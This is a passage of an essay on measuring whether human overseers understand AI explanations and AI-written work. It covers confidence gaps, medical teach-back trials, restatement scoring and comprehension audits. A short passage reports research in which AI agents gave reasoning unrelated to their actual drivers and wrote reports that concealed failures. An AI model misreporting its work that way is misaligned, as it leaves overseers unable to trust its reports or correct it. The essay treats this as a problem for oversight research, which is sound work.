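A tester can check for this directly by asking for a percentage. After each answer, the overseer states how likely it is that the answer is right. Averaging these figures and subtracting the share of correct answers gives the confidence gap:

confidence gap = mean confidence − percentage correct

A positive gap means overconfidence. The calculation needs percentages because a rating such as 3.81 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right. On a question with two possible answers, the scale should run from 50 per cent, for a pure guess, to 100.

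Suppose a larger bank tests 20 credit managers on the loan rule. Each predicts its decision for five applicants without the explanation and for five others with it, which gives 100 answers of each kind. Half the managers get the two sets of applicants in the opposite order, in case one set is easier. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
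|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 65% | 85% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 63% |
| Confidence gap | 4 points | 22 points |
| Mean confidence when right | 71% | 86% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 56% | 83% |

With the explanation, the managers' confidence rose by 20 points and their accuracy by 2, so the gap between the two grew by 18. The bank would have missed this if it had measured only confidence, which would have made the explanation look like a success, or only accuracy, which would have made it look harmless. A manager who is 65 per cent sure of a prediction might check the applicant's file, but at 85 per cent she might not bother.

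The bank should allow for chance before reading much into small differences. With 100 answers, of which 63 are right, the 95 per cent margin of error on accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 points either way. The original gap of 4 points could easily be chance, and so could the 2-point gain in accuracy. A gap of 22 points is too large to dismiss in this way. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because five answers from one manager tell the bank less than single answers from five managers.

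The last two rows of the table show that the explanation also made managers' doubt a worse guide to which cases needed checking. Without the explanation, managers were 15 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With it, the difference was only 3 points, so doubt was almost useless as a sign of error. A bank could have this problem even if its overall gap is small, so it should calculate both the gap and this difference.

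An average gap between confidence and accuracy can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose managers are 75 per cent confident about every applicant, but judge 95 per cent of salaried applicants correctly and only 55 per cent of seasonal workers. If the test contains equal numbers of each, accuracy is 75 per cent and the gap is zero, even though the managers are overconfident by 20 points about seasonal workers like Dana. The bank should therefore calculate the gap separately for each type of case that matters.

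A manager can have no gap between her confidence and her accuracy and still not understand the rule, for example if she is right half the time and knows it. She is less dangerous than a manager who is wrong and certain, since she is more likely to ask for help, but she still fails the test. The test therefore needs a pass mark for accuracy as well as a measure of the gap.

### What self-reports are still good for

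Self-reports can be useful even if they don't measure understanding precisely. An overseer can point out which sentence was confusing, which can't be learned from a test score. Ratings also sometimes rise and fall with understanding, as they did in the two larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which people found written accounts of a model's reasoning more convincing than technical explanations alone about nine times out of ten, and their measured understanding also tended to improve.

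The bank could test the claim about confusing sentences by asking its 20 managers to mark anything unclear before they answer Dana's case. Suppose three managers mark the sentence about average deposits over three months, and two of them get the case wrong. Of the 17 who mark nothing, six get it wrong. A mark would be a good reason to look at the sentence again, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that a manager had understood, because six of the eight who got the case wrong had reported no difficulty. In this invented example, a quarter of the managers who got the case wrong had marked the sentence, which is close to the 20 per cent that Engel and colleagues found among patients.

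Better questions may help a little. "How well could you explain, step by step, how the rule calculates income?" is harder to answer with a vague yes than "Did you understand?", and people tend to rate themselves lower when a question focuses on the mechanism. Having people write an explanation first can also lower their ratings, as it did in Chromik's supervised group. However, lower ratings do not show where the gaps are. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people who explained one thing also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained. A manager who struggles to explain the income calculation might also become less sure about missed payments, even if she understands that part perfectly.

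Training can improve self-assessment. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI. A tutorial that showed people the correct answers and why their own were wrong helped them judge their own performance, but explanations of the AI's advice did not. However, people who had underestimated themselves used the AI's advice less well after the tutorial, possibly because they began to think they were better than the AI. The tutorial also depended on testing people, so a bank that wanted to rely on its managers' self-reports to avoid writing questions with known answers would have to write them anyway.

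## Teach-back: the procedure and what medical trials found

A credit manager who is unaware of gaps in her understanding of the loan rule may still reveal them when she explains it to someone else. Hospitals use this idea in teach-back, which researchers have tested on several thousand patients.

In teach-back, a patient's first attempt to restate the information shows how well the original explanation worked, and the corrections that follow should improve the patient's understanding. Most medical studies have measured only this improvement, by comparing what patients know after teach-back with what others know after an ordinary conversation. For oversight, these studies help show how much correction improves understanding and whether someone who can restate information will still know it later.

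### The procedure

Staff carry out teach-back in different ways, and Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, found no standard definition. A full version has five steps. Suppose a patient has to take an antibiotic three times a day for a week:

1. The nurse explains the treatment and then makes a framing statement, such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly."
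2. The nurse asks an open question, such as "How will you take these tablets at home?", and the patient answers in their own words.
3. The nurse compares the answer with the points the patient needs to know. This patient says "twice a day" and doesn't mention a week.
4. The nurse explains those two points again in different words, perhaps by linking each tablet to a meal.
5. The nurse asks the patient to explain again, and continues correcting and asking until the answer is complete.

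When patients are learning a physical skill, such as measuring medicine with a syringe, they demonstrate it instead of explaining it. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) calls this "show-back".

Seely and colleagues include the framing statement because it puts the burden on the explainer, which may spare the patient embarrassment. But according to *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, seven studies of teach-back found better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction, and patients in one study found it condescending. Experienced overseers might object even more strongly, so a bank could reasonably tell its managers that it is testing the AI's explanation.

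Teach-back differs from ordinary practice mainly in its open question. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* sets out two ways for a surgeon to end a conversation about removing a gallbladder. In the usual ending, the surgeon asks "What questions do you have?", answers them and asks for consent. A patient who has understood nothing can get through this by having no questions. In the teach-back ending, the surgeon asks the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives, then clarifies the key points and corrects specific mistakes.

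A tester needs to score the patient's understanding, unlike a nurse who only wants to correct mistakes. One simple scale runs from 1 for no comprehension to 4 for complete comprehension, with a separate score for each topic. The tester should score the first attempt before correcting anything, because almost everyone will eventually succeed if the procedure is repeated enough times. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease learned to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86 per cent used it correctly, and after a second round all of them did. The final score would have been the same with much clearer or much worse original instructions.

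Testers should also record the conversations, because people overestimate how often they check understanding. Seely and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60 per cent of the time but actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time. After training, they used it 53 per cent of the time. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88 per cent of research staff reported confirming participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether there were any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that staff had not confirmed understanding in nearly 83 per cent of them.

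### The Dutch emergency department study

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 adults who left a hospital emergency department in Delft with a new diagnosis. From June to November 2018, 239 patients had the usual conversation with a doctor before going home. The nurses then spent a week learning teach-back. From November to January, another 244 patients had the usual conversation and then teach-back with a nurse.

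A researcher listened to each conversation and then asked the patient about the diagnosis, the treatment, any follow-up appointments, and which symptoms should prompt them to return to a doctor. The researcher scored the answers on the four-point scale described above and asked the same questions by telephone two to four days later. The table shows the percentage of patients whose comprehension was incomplete.

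| Topic | At discharge: usual care | At discharge: teach-back | After 2–4 days: usual care | After 2–4 days: teach-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 18.8% | 2.5% | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| Treatment | 21.8% | 4.1% | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Follow-up appointments | 13.4% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Reasons to return | 41.3% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 30.1% |
| At least one topic | 49.0% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 34.1% |

At discharge, the share of patients with at least one gap was 37 percentage points lower after teach-back. A few days later, the difference was 19 points. It shrank mostly because the share with a gap almost tripled in the teach-back group, while it rose only slightly in the usual-care group. The researchers could not reach 72 patients by telephone, so the later figures cover somewhat fewer patients.

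Part of the early advantage was probably due to rehearsal. The nurse had covered the same four topics shortly before the researcher asked about them, so patients had just practised their answers and heard the corrections. The telephone results are a better guide to what patients had learned, although the questions were the same. Patients never had to apply the information to a new case, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar symptom was a reason to go back.

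The researchers also did not assign patients at random. In the teach-back group, 42 per cent had higher education, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, and fewer patients left at the busiest time of day. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but other things may have changed at the hospital between summer and winter. The researchers who scored the answers also knew which patients had received teach-back. These problems could explain some of the 19-point difference, but probably not all.

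Teach-back also could not reveal what a doctor had left out, because the researcher asked only about topics the doctor had mentioned. Doctors told only 63 per cent of patients which symptoms should bring them back. Some of the others had fractures, and nurses explained the warning signs while fitting a cast, but a patient who had heard nothing about warning signs could finish the interview without showing a gap. Similarly, teach-back would not have exposed the missing fact in the AI's first explanation of the loan rule.

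Teach-back took 1 minute 39 seconds on average, on top of a conversation that lasted 3 minutes 11 seconds. The longest took almost nine minutes. Mahajan and colleagues consider this practical for a busy department. It would also take little time at a bank whose managers have to understand one rule, but far more for an overseer who reads hundreds of explanations a day.

### Randomised trials

Griffey, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction*, randomly assigned 408 emergency patients to teach-back or standard instructions, which avoided the problem of comparing summer patients with winter ones. The patients had limited health literacy, meaning that they found health information hard to understand and use. After receiving the instructions, they answered questions in a recorded interview, and the researchers rated how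 closely their answers matched the medical record.

Patients in the teach-back group better understood their medication, how to look after themselves and their follow-up instructions. These differences were statistically significant (P values below 0.03), but P values do not show how large an improvement was. The trial found no significant difference on the other topics, which included the reasons to return. The Dutch patients had improved most on that topic, and it is arguably the one where a mistake is most dangerous.

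Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010), in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, tested a similar method with 575 patients awaiting planned operations at seven US veterans' hospitals. The hospitals already used a computer program to guide patients through consent. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers added repeat-back, in which patients had to recount what they had heard. All the patients then completed a questionnaire about their own operation.

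The repeat-back group scored 71.4 per cent on average and the other group 68.2 per cent. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.03) but small. The difference was largest among patients having surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, who scored 73.4 per cent with repeat-back and 67.7 per cent without it. Repeat-back added 2.6 minutes.

The gain of about 3 points and the 37 points in the Dutch study measure different things. The Dutch figure is the drop in the share of patients with any gap. The average Dutch score rose only from 3.72 to 3.95 on a scale of 1 to 4, equivalent to a rise from about 91 to 98 on a scale of 0 to 100. The Dutch effect was still larger, but the difference between the two studies' effects is much smaller than the difference between 3 and 37.

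In the American trial, patients in the repeat-back group could not sign the consent form until they had satisfactorily expressed its key elements (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014, *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*). Patients who met this requirement still got more than a quarter of the questionnaire wrong on average. Some questions may have covered details outside the key elements, and some staff may have accepted vague answers. Even so, a satisfactory restatement did not guarantee that a patient could answer other questions about the same operation.

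Repeat-back had little effect on how patients felt about the consent process. In the repeat-back group, 69 per cent strongly agreed that the consent information was easy to understand, compared with 67 per cent in the other group. The one clear difference was that 80 per cent of the repeat-back group felt they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery, compared with 69 per cent of the other group.

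Neither trial shows whether people act correctly on what they have restated. Some of the trials with parents that Şenol and colleagues reviewed come closer, because the researchers watched people measure a child's liquid medicine. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4 per cent of parents and other carers in the teach-back group made a dosing error with daily medicines, compared with 47.8 per cent of those who had standard counselling. In a 2024 trial, Carroll and colleagues observed doses at home a few days after the child left hospital and found errors in 30.4 per cent of the teach-back group and 54.2 per cent of the other group.

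People cannot achieve these impressive results by memorising a sentence. However, both teach-back groups also received illustrated instructions and a demonstration of the dose, so the trials cannot show how much of the benefit came from teach-back. In Carroll's trial, the groups did not differ significantly in whether people knew the medicine's name, its purpose, how often to give it or how to store it.

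A 2018 trial by A. Y. Chen and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of teach-back of any in the review. All 85 participants, who were caring for young children, saw a visual guide to how much fluoride toothpaste to use, and about half also did teach-back. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.40). The trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The visual guide may also have worked well enough to leave little for teach-back to correct.

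Evidence on patients' health is mixed too. Seely and colleagues describe two studies of people with heart failure that found no link between how much patients learned and how often they returned to hospital. They also cite an analysis of several studies in which teach-back at discharge reduced readmissions within 30 days by 45 per cent, but that figure is uncertain because there were few trials and a high risk of selection bias.

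### Why the reviews disagree

A review by Talevski and colleagues found teach-back effective in 19 of 20 studies. But Şenol and colleagues report that a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, covering randomised trials with adult patients and the people caring for them, found no consistent effect on knowledge. It did find improvements in self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can do what is necessary) and in whether they followed health advice, though the evidence for these improvements was of low or very low certainty.

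Şenol and colleagues were also cautious in their own review, published in October 2026. It covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, all involving parents or others caring for children. They assessed 14 results from these trials for bias and judged none to be at low risk. They had moderate confidence in the evidence on dosing errors and low confidence in the evidence on knowledge of medicines.

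Weak study designs explain part of the disagreement. Only nine of the 20 studies in the 2020 review were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated seven of the 20 as weak. Some had no comparison group. In one of these, all 52 emergency patients clearly understood how to take opioid painkillers after teach-back, but nobody can tell how many would have understood without it.

The reviews also counted different outcomes. Talevski and colleagues included benefits of any kind, so their successes include happier breast cancer patients and less anxious women awaiting a caesarean. Vick's discouraging result was about knowledge. Teach-back could reassure people and help them follow advice without teaching them much. If so, both reviews would be right. But a bank needs its managers to understand the loan rule, so reassuring them would not be enough.

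The 2020 review also seems to have used a loose standard for effectiveness. In one of its studies, teach-back improved recall immediately but made no difference two weeks later. In another, with 637 callers to a telephone health service, neither of the two reported improvements was statistically significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.06 for both). Since the review counted only one of its 20 studies as a failure, it must have counted at least one of these two as a success.

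Timing may be another reason for the disagreement. The study with the two-week follow-up compared 171 people with diabetes who received either education alone or education with teach-back. Teach-back appeared to work on the first day, but the benefit had faded by the follow-up. The Dutch results also faded, and *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence*, a review of studies in chronic disease, found limited evidence that patients retained what they learned.

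Some benefits lasted longer. In a trial with 83 diabetes patients, the teach-back group knew more than the others six weeks later. In another, with 66 postmenopausal women, the teach-back group knew more about looking after themselves a month later. Both trials used several teaching sessions, so repetition may have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the study in which the benefit disappeared within two weeks also used more than one session.

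The name "teach-back" also covers different activities. For the Dutch patients it was a conversation of under two minutes, while for a group of breast cancer patients in the 2020 review it was part of 8 to 11 sessions of up to two hours each. Studies often report little about how well staff carried it out. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found only five studies that clearly described structured training for the people delivering it. When a trial finds no benefit, it can be hard to tell whether teach-back failed or staff did not do it properly.

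Many of the trials with parents tested teach-back as one part of a package, so the large reductions in dosing errors are only weak evidence for teach-back itself. Similarly, an asthma programme that reduced children's odds of going into hospital by about two-thirds also included home visits, supportive calls and teaching at school. The 2020 review excluded most such packages, so they do not explain its favourable result.

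The evidence suggests that teach-back corrects many misunderstandings on the day, but its lasting effect on knowledge is uncertain and may be small. This is a reason to doubt teach-back as a way of teaching overseers, but a much weaker objection to using the first restatement as a test, because a test only has to find gaps in understanding. In Delft, four short questions revealed at least one gap in half of the patients who had the usual conversation.

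### Quizzes and longer discussions

Informed consent is probably the closest medical parallel to an overseer's approval, because in both cases a signature is supposed to mean that the person understood what they agreed to. Patients often sign without that understanding. *Informed consent* (2009) reviewed research on patients who had agreed to surgery and found adequate overall understanding in only 6 of the 21 studies that measured it, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14.

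People who join medical research also misunderstand what they have agreed to. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies of clinical trial participants. In one American study of 50 cancer patients, 90 per cent knew that they could withdraw, but only 20 per cent understood the risks. Across studies, the share of people who understood randomisation (assigning treatments by chance) ranged from 10 to 96 per cent. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent discussion and others up to five years later, so a comprehension figure means little unless we know what people were asked and when.

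In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve these results. The table leaves out seven miscellaneous methods. Its last column gives the average improvement, in standard deviations, across the trials that the reviewers could combine.

| Method | Number tested | Share that significantly improved understanding | Average improvement |
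|---|---|---|---|
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 16 | 31% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Rewritten or redesigned consent form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 33% | Not calculated |

The average improvement for rewritten forms, 1.73 standard deviations, looks too large. For 14 of the 22 forms, scores rose by 5 percentage points or less, if at all, so a few large successes probably account for the average. One simplified booklet raised scores from 64 to 85 per cent, but several other forms written in simpler language made almost no difference.

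Longer discussions had a more believable average effect, but their results were also uneven. In the most successful large trial, 230 cancer patients received the usual explanation, either alone or followed by a telephone call from a specialist nurse. The call raised scores from 66 to 83 per cent. Among 113 patients with HIV, an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor raised scores only from 60 to 63 per cent, which was not significant. When researchers in India replaced individual counselling with a group discussion, scores stayed at 73 per cent. Extra time evidently helps only if it goes to what people have misunderstood.

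A quiz with feedback is meant to find those points, and it is more promising than its one success in three trials suggests. In the successful trial, 100 older volunteers answered questions about a study, and those in the quiz group could repeat the quiz up to three times if they made mistakes. They scored 89 per cent and the others 69 per cent, although practice with the questions may have helped. In the other two trials, staff questioned patients with mental illness during the explanation and then gave them the correct answers. Scores rose by 11 points in one trial and 10 in the other, but the trials had only 24 and 32 participants, too few to rule out chance as the cause of gains that size. The trial by Fink and colleagues had enough patients to detect a gain a third as large.

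Quizzes may also have longer-lasting effects than a single conversation. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* lists a trial with patients awaiting surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. After the usual education, some patients took a knowledge test and received feedback on their answers. They did better than the others on knowledge tests when they entered hospital, when they left, and six months after the operation. Taking a test several times is also practice, so the feedback may not be the only cause. Repeated practice could still help an overseer who uses the same explanation for months. The bank could test its credit managers again a few weeks after they first explain the loan rule, with a new applicant each time.

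## Asking people to explain AI output back, from single explanations to audits of AI-written work

A nurse can correct a patient who wrongly repeats a dose as "twice a day" because she knows the right dose. Someone who asks a credit manager to restate an AI's explanation may not know whether the explanation is right. An accurate restatement shows that the manager took in the explanation, but not that it is true.

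Suppose the AI had told the bank that its loan rule averages deposits over twelve months, when the code uses three. A manager who answers "twelve months" has read the explanation carefully but is wrong about the rule. The tester therefore has to compare her answer with both the explanation and the answer key, which the bank prepared beforehand from its code and records.

| Matches the explanation? | Matches the answer key? | Likely cause | What the bank should do |
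|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation is true and she took it in | Nothing |
| Yes | No | The explanation is false | Correct it and tell everyone who read it |
| No | Yes | The explanation is false or silent, and she knows the answer from elsewhere | Correct the explanation |
| No | No | She misread the explanation, or it is unclear | Correct her, and rewrite it if others make the same mistake |

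AI agents can give false accounts of their work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. It also describes experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A tester who took the answer key from the plan would also be wrong to assume that the agent had followed it.

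In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, with help from an AI coding agent. The data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave AI agents only the task description, the agents built the substitute from the same facts they then used to predict it. The resulting models scored about 90 per cent accuracy or more, but only because the inputs already contained the answer. Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted work with this flaw. Any of them could have restated the accuracy figure correctly without knowing that it was meaningless.

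### Telling understanding from repetition

Ma and colleagues used interviews and what participants said as they worked to assess their understanding on five questions: whether they knew which model they had built, what stood in for leaving the company, which facts the model used, that the real record was missing, and whether the model was circular. Each answer earned 2 points if right, 1 if partly right and 0 if wrong. These questions are hard to answer by repeating the agent's report, because the report may not mention the choices they concern.

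A written explanation is easier to repeat, so the bank needs a scale that gives little credit for repetition. It could score the income calculation like this:

| Score | What the manager does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives a wrong answer or none | "It uses her yearly salary." |
| 1 | Repeats the explanation | "It uses average deposits over the past three months." |
| 2 | Explains it in her own words and names a consequence | "Earlier pay doesn't count, so someone who only works in summer can seem to have no income." |
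| 3 | Answers a follow-up that the explanation does not cover | "It would refuse Dana from February to May and approve her in the other months." |

The last answer requires a calculation. Dana earns €6,000 a month from May to October and would repay €600 a month. If she applies on 1 June, the past three months include one month's pay, so her average income is €2,000 and the repayments take up 30 per cent of it, below the 35 per cent limit. If she applies on 1 February, the past three months include no pay. A manager who uses the right method but makes an arithmetic mistake should still get the 3, because the bank is not testing arithmetic.

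Graders check each answer against the answer key, so an answer that wrongly describes a twelve-month average scores 0, however eloquent it is. The bank might accept a score of 2 on most facts and require a 3 on the must-pass ones.

As with teach-back in hospitals, the bank should score the first attempt separately. Suppose 20 managers explain the income calculation and eight of them score at least 2. The tester corrects the other twelve, then asks them about a new applicant who has just returned from unpaid leave. Ten of the twelve now score at least 2. The first result, 8 out of 20, measures the explanation, which most of the managers could not use. The combined result after correction, 18 out of 20, measures how many managers are ready to use the rule.

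### Who should examine

The model that wrote the explanation should not grade the answers alone. If it wrongly treats the rule as using twelve months, it will mark "three months" as a mistake and give credit to the managers it misled. A different model might not make that error, but it could still miss what matters most.

Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra as a grader to suggest scores for the 20 participants' work on eight points each, 160 in all. Two human experts checked the suggestions and changed only 15, so the grader seems to have been right 91 per cent of the time. But most of the changes were on one point, whether the model was circular. The grader got at least eight of the 20 scores on that point wrong (40 per cent), so it was unreliable on the flaw that the task was designed to expose. The experts also saw the suggested scores before deciding, so they may have overlooked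 other mistakes. The grader was marking written work, and its accuracy on spoken explanations could be better or worse.

An AI can still help with the questioning. *Primer* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool with a "Teachback" mode, in which a student explains a concept to an AI character who asks questions and misunderstands things. The teacher reviews and approves the assessment criteria beforehand. A bank could have a similar character play a confused new colleague, while a person who knows the code sets the criteria and checks the grades. Mollick and colleagues call the tool experimental and advise against classroom use without safeguards and further testing.

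### Correcting a wrong reading

People may keep a wrong idea even after they are given the right answer. Xuan and colleagues saw this when they interviewed nine people before their experiment on credit card limits. The interviewees drew conclusions that a chart did not support, and many kept their first interpretation after seeing a dashboard with other charts that did answer their questions. One had wrongly used a set of curves to rank factors by importance. When a second chart seemed to match the ranking, the participant took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that simply responded to questions with a suitable chart did not reliably help either.

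The researchers concluded that people also had to learn why their first interpretation was wrong. They therefore built the chatbot that they later used in the experiment, the Explanation Navigator, which treats a question as a possible sign of misunderstanding. It handles each question in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer that.
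3. If not, it explains why not.
4. It shows a chart that can answer the question and explains why that chart is suitable.

The design also reduces the answer-key problem, because the researchers wrote the reference notes on what each chart can and cannot show, and ordinary code calculates the charts. A language model still interprets the questions and words the replies.

The experiment also tested a version that stopped after the third step. Users of either version had to ask at least ten questions while looking at two sample applicants, then took a test on two new ones. The table shows how often people recognised that a chart could not answer a question.

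| What people had before the test | Chart of each factor's contribution | Chart of what happens if one factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| The chart and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Explaining the limits helped, and showing where the answer could be found helped further. The people with no chatbot spent about six minutes less on the study, so having less practice may account for part of their disadvantage. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the two chatbots, because people spent similar amounts of time with each. Even with the full version, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The test came straight after the practice, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

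A tester who corrects a credit manager can do the same thing. If she says that self-employed applicants who meet the rule's conditions default half as often as others, the tester should explain that the figure comes only from salaried borrowers, besides telling her that she is wrong. He should then tell her what the bank knows about self-employed borrowers, or that it knows nothing.

### What people understand of work that AI did for them

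In the tests described so far, the overseer has an explanation to restate. But people who approve AI-written code or research may have only the work itself, and may have learned little about it while the AI produced it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a programming library. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas the tasks covered.

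According to Anthropic, the developers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and those without it scored 67 per cent. The difference reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but it is substantial either way (P = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster. The scores differed most on debugging questions, which involve identifying what is wrong with a piece of code and are probably the closest to an overseer's job. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided.

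How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
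| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect more curious developers rather than a better approach. Still, the people in the first row also let the AI write their code and got the highest scores, so using AI to write code evidently doesn't have to prevent someone from understanding it. The experiment covered about an hour of learning something new, with a chat assistant that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which people can use with less thought.

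The professionals in the study by Ma and colleagues did use an agent, and those who finished the work often didn't understand it. Two designers submitted complete solutions and scored zero on the five questions. Participants who understood more had completed 30 per cent of the required work on average, compared with 76 per cent for those who understood less. People with more experience of data science averaged 51 per cent on understanding, compared with 22 per cent for the others, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the job to several agents and run out of time to read the result. The study was small and the deadline was tight, so people with more time might have both finished the work and understood it. Still, the study shows that a manager cannot judge whether staff understand a piece of work by how finished it is.

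How much they need to understand is the subject of a proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding a person must keep, in a given role and with AI assistance, for their oversight to mean anything. It consists of three abilities:

- **Verification:** finding unsupported steps and contradictions in the AI's output, however fluent it is.
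- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure, without an AI summary.
- **Boundary awareness:** recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or referring the case to someone else.

Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another, so a tester should not average them. A credit manager who can reconstruct the loan rule perfectly is still below the threshold if they would apply it to self-employed people without considering whether it fits them.

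Lin and colleagues recommend occasional checks without AI help. For example, a software engineer might diagnose a planted bug, or a doctor might review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors. They also warn that if an employer rewards speed, people will type stock answers to get past the checks, so the questions should be specific to the case and appear mainly when a case is new, uncertain or important. If staff still cannot reach the threshold, the employer should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can.

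The weakest part of the proposal is the idea of a threshold. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls too low, but they report no experiment that found such a point and do not say how to measure it. Oversight could just as well worsen gradually as understanding declines. The three abilities are useful in either case, but an employer has to choose its own pass mark.

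### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues responded to the growing volume of AI-written work by proposing comprehension audits, which would apply unaided checks to companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. In 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations, they found that regular contributors' median output almost tripled between early 2024 and spring 2026. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent on changes with detectable AI use and by 54 per cent on the rest. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and public projects may differ from a company's private ones. But if reviewers are reading less closely, flaws in AI-written code could end up in the next model, where they are hard to detect and expensive to fix.

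An audit examines a contribution, which is a meaningful unit of work such as an experiment and its conclusions, or a change in how the company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much the AI did. The process has six stages:

1. **Onboarding:** auditors with expert technical knowledge learn the company's systems, methods and standards.
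2. **Monitoring:** they follow its code, experiments and planned releases, and watch for signs of falling attention.
3. **Selection:** within a fixed budget, they choose contributions at random, for their importance or because of warning signs.
4. **Audit:** they study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice and write a graded report.
5. **Response:** the team can ask for corrections or appeal, and must remedy any serious gaps.
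6. **Strategic updates:** the auditors and a review board look for trends across audits and improve the grading criteria.

The proposal answers the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models by setting three tiers of depth:

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed | Thorough knowledge |
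| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Good general knowledge and evidence of care |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Auditors can use AI to prepare, but in the meeting they too must rely on their own understanding.

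At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. Five people could meet this standard even if each understood only one part and nobody saw how the parts interact. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a higher bar for collective understanding, requiring people to combine their expertise and examine their disagreements. An auditor could test this by asking questions that span two people's areas.

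Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model for other teams to use. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to runs that stop early. He says the system excludes them, but the code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the system could promote a model from an unfinished run. Nobody there knows whether that has happened, and the team fails. The team's ordinary records had looked healthy and showed that a human had reviewed every code change.

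In the second case, an engineer got a strange test result, reran the test and reported the new figure without finding the cause. He can list the plausible causes and say why he postponed the investigation, but he admits under the auditor's questioning that he cannot justify discarding the first result. His team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests understanding and not scientific judgement. This keeps the grade's meaning clear, but a pass is therefore not evidence that the work is sound.

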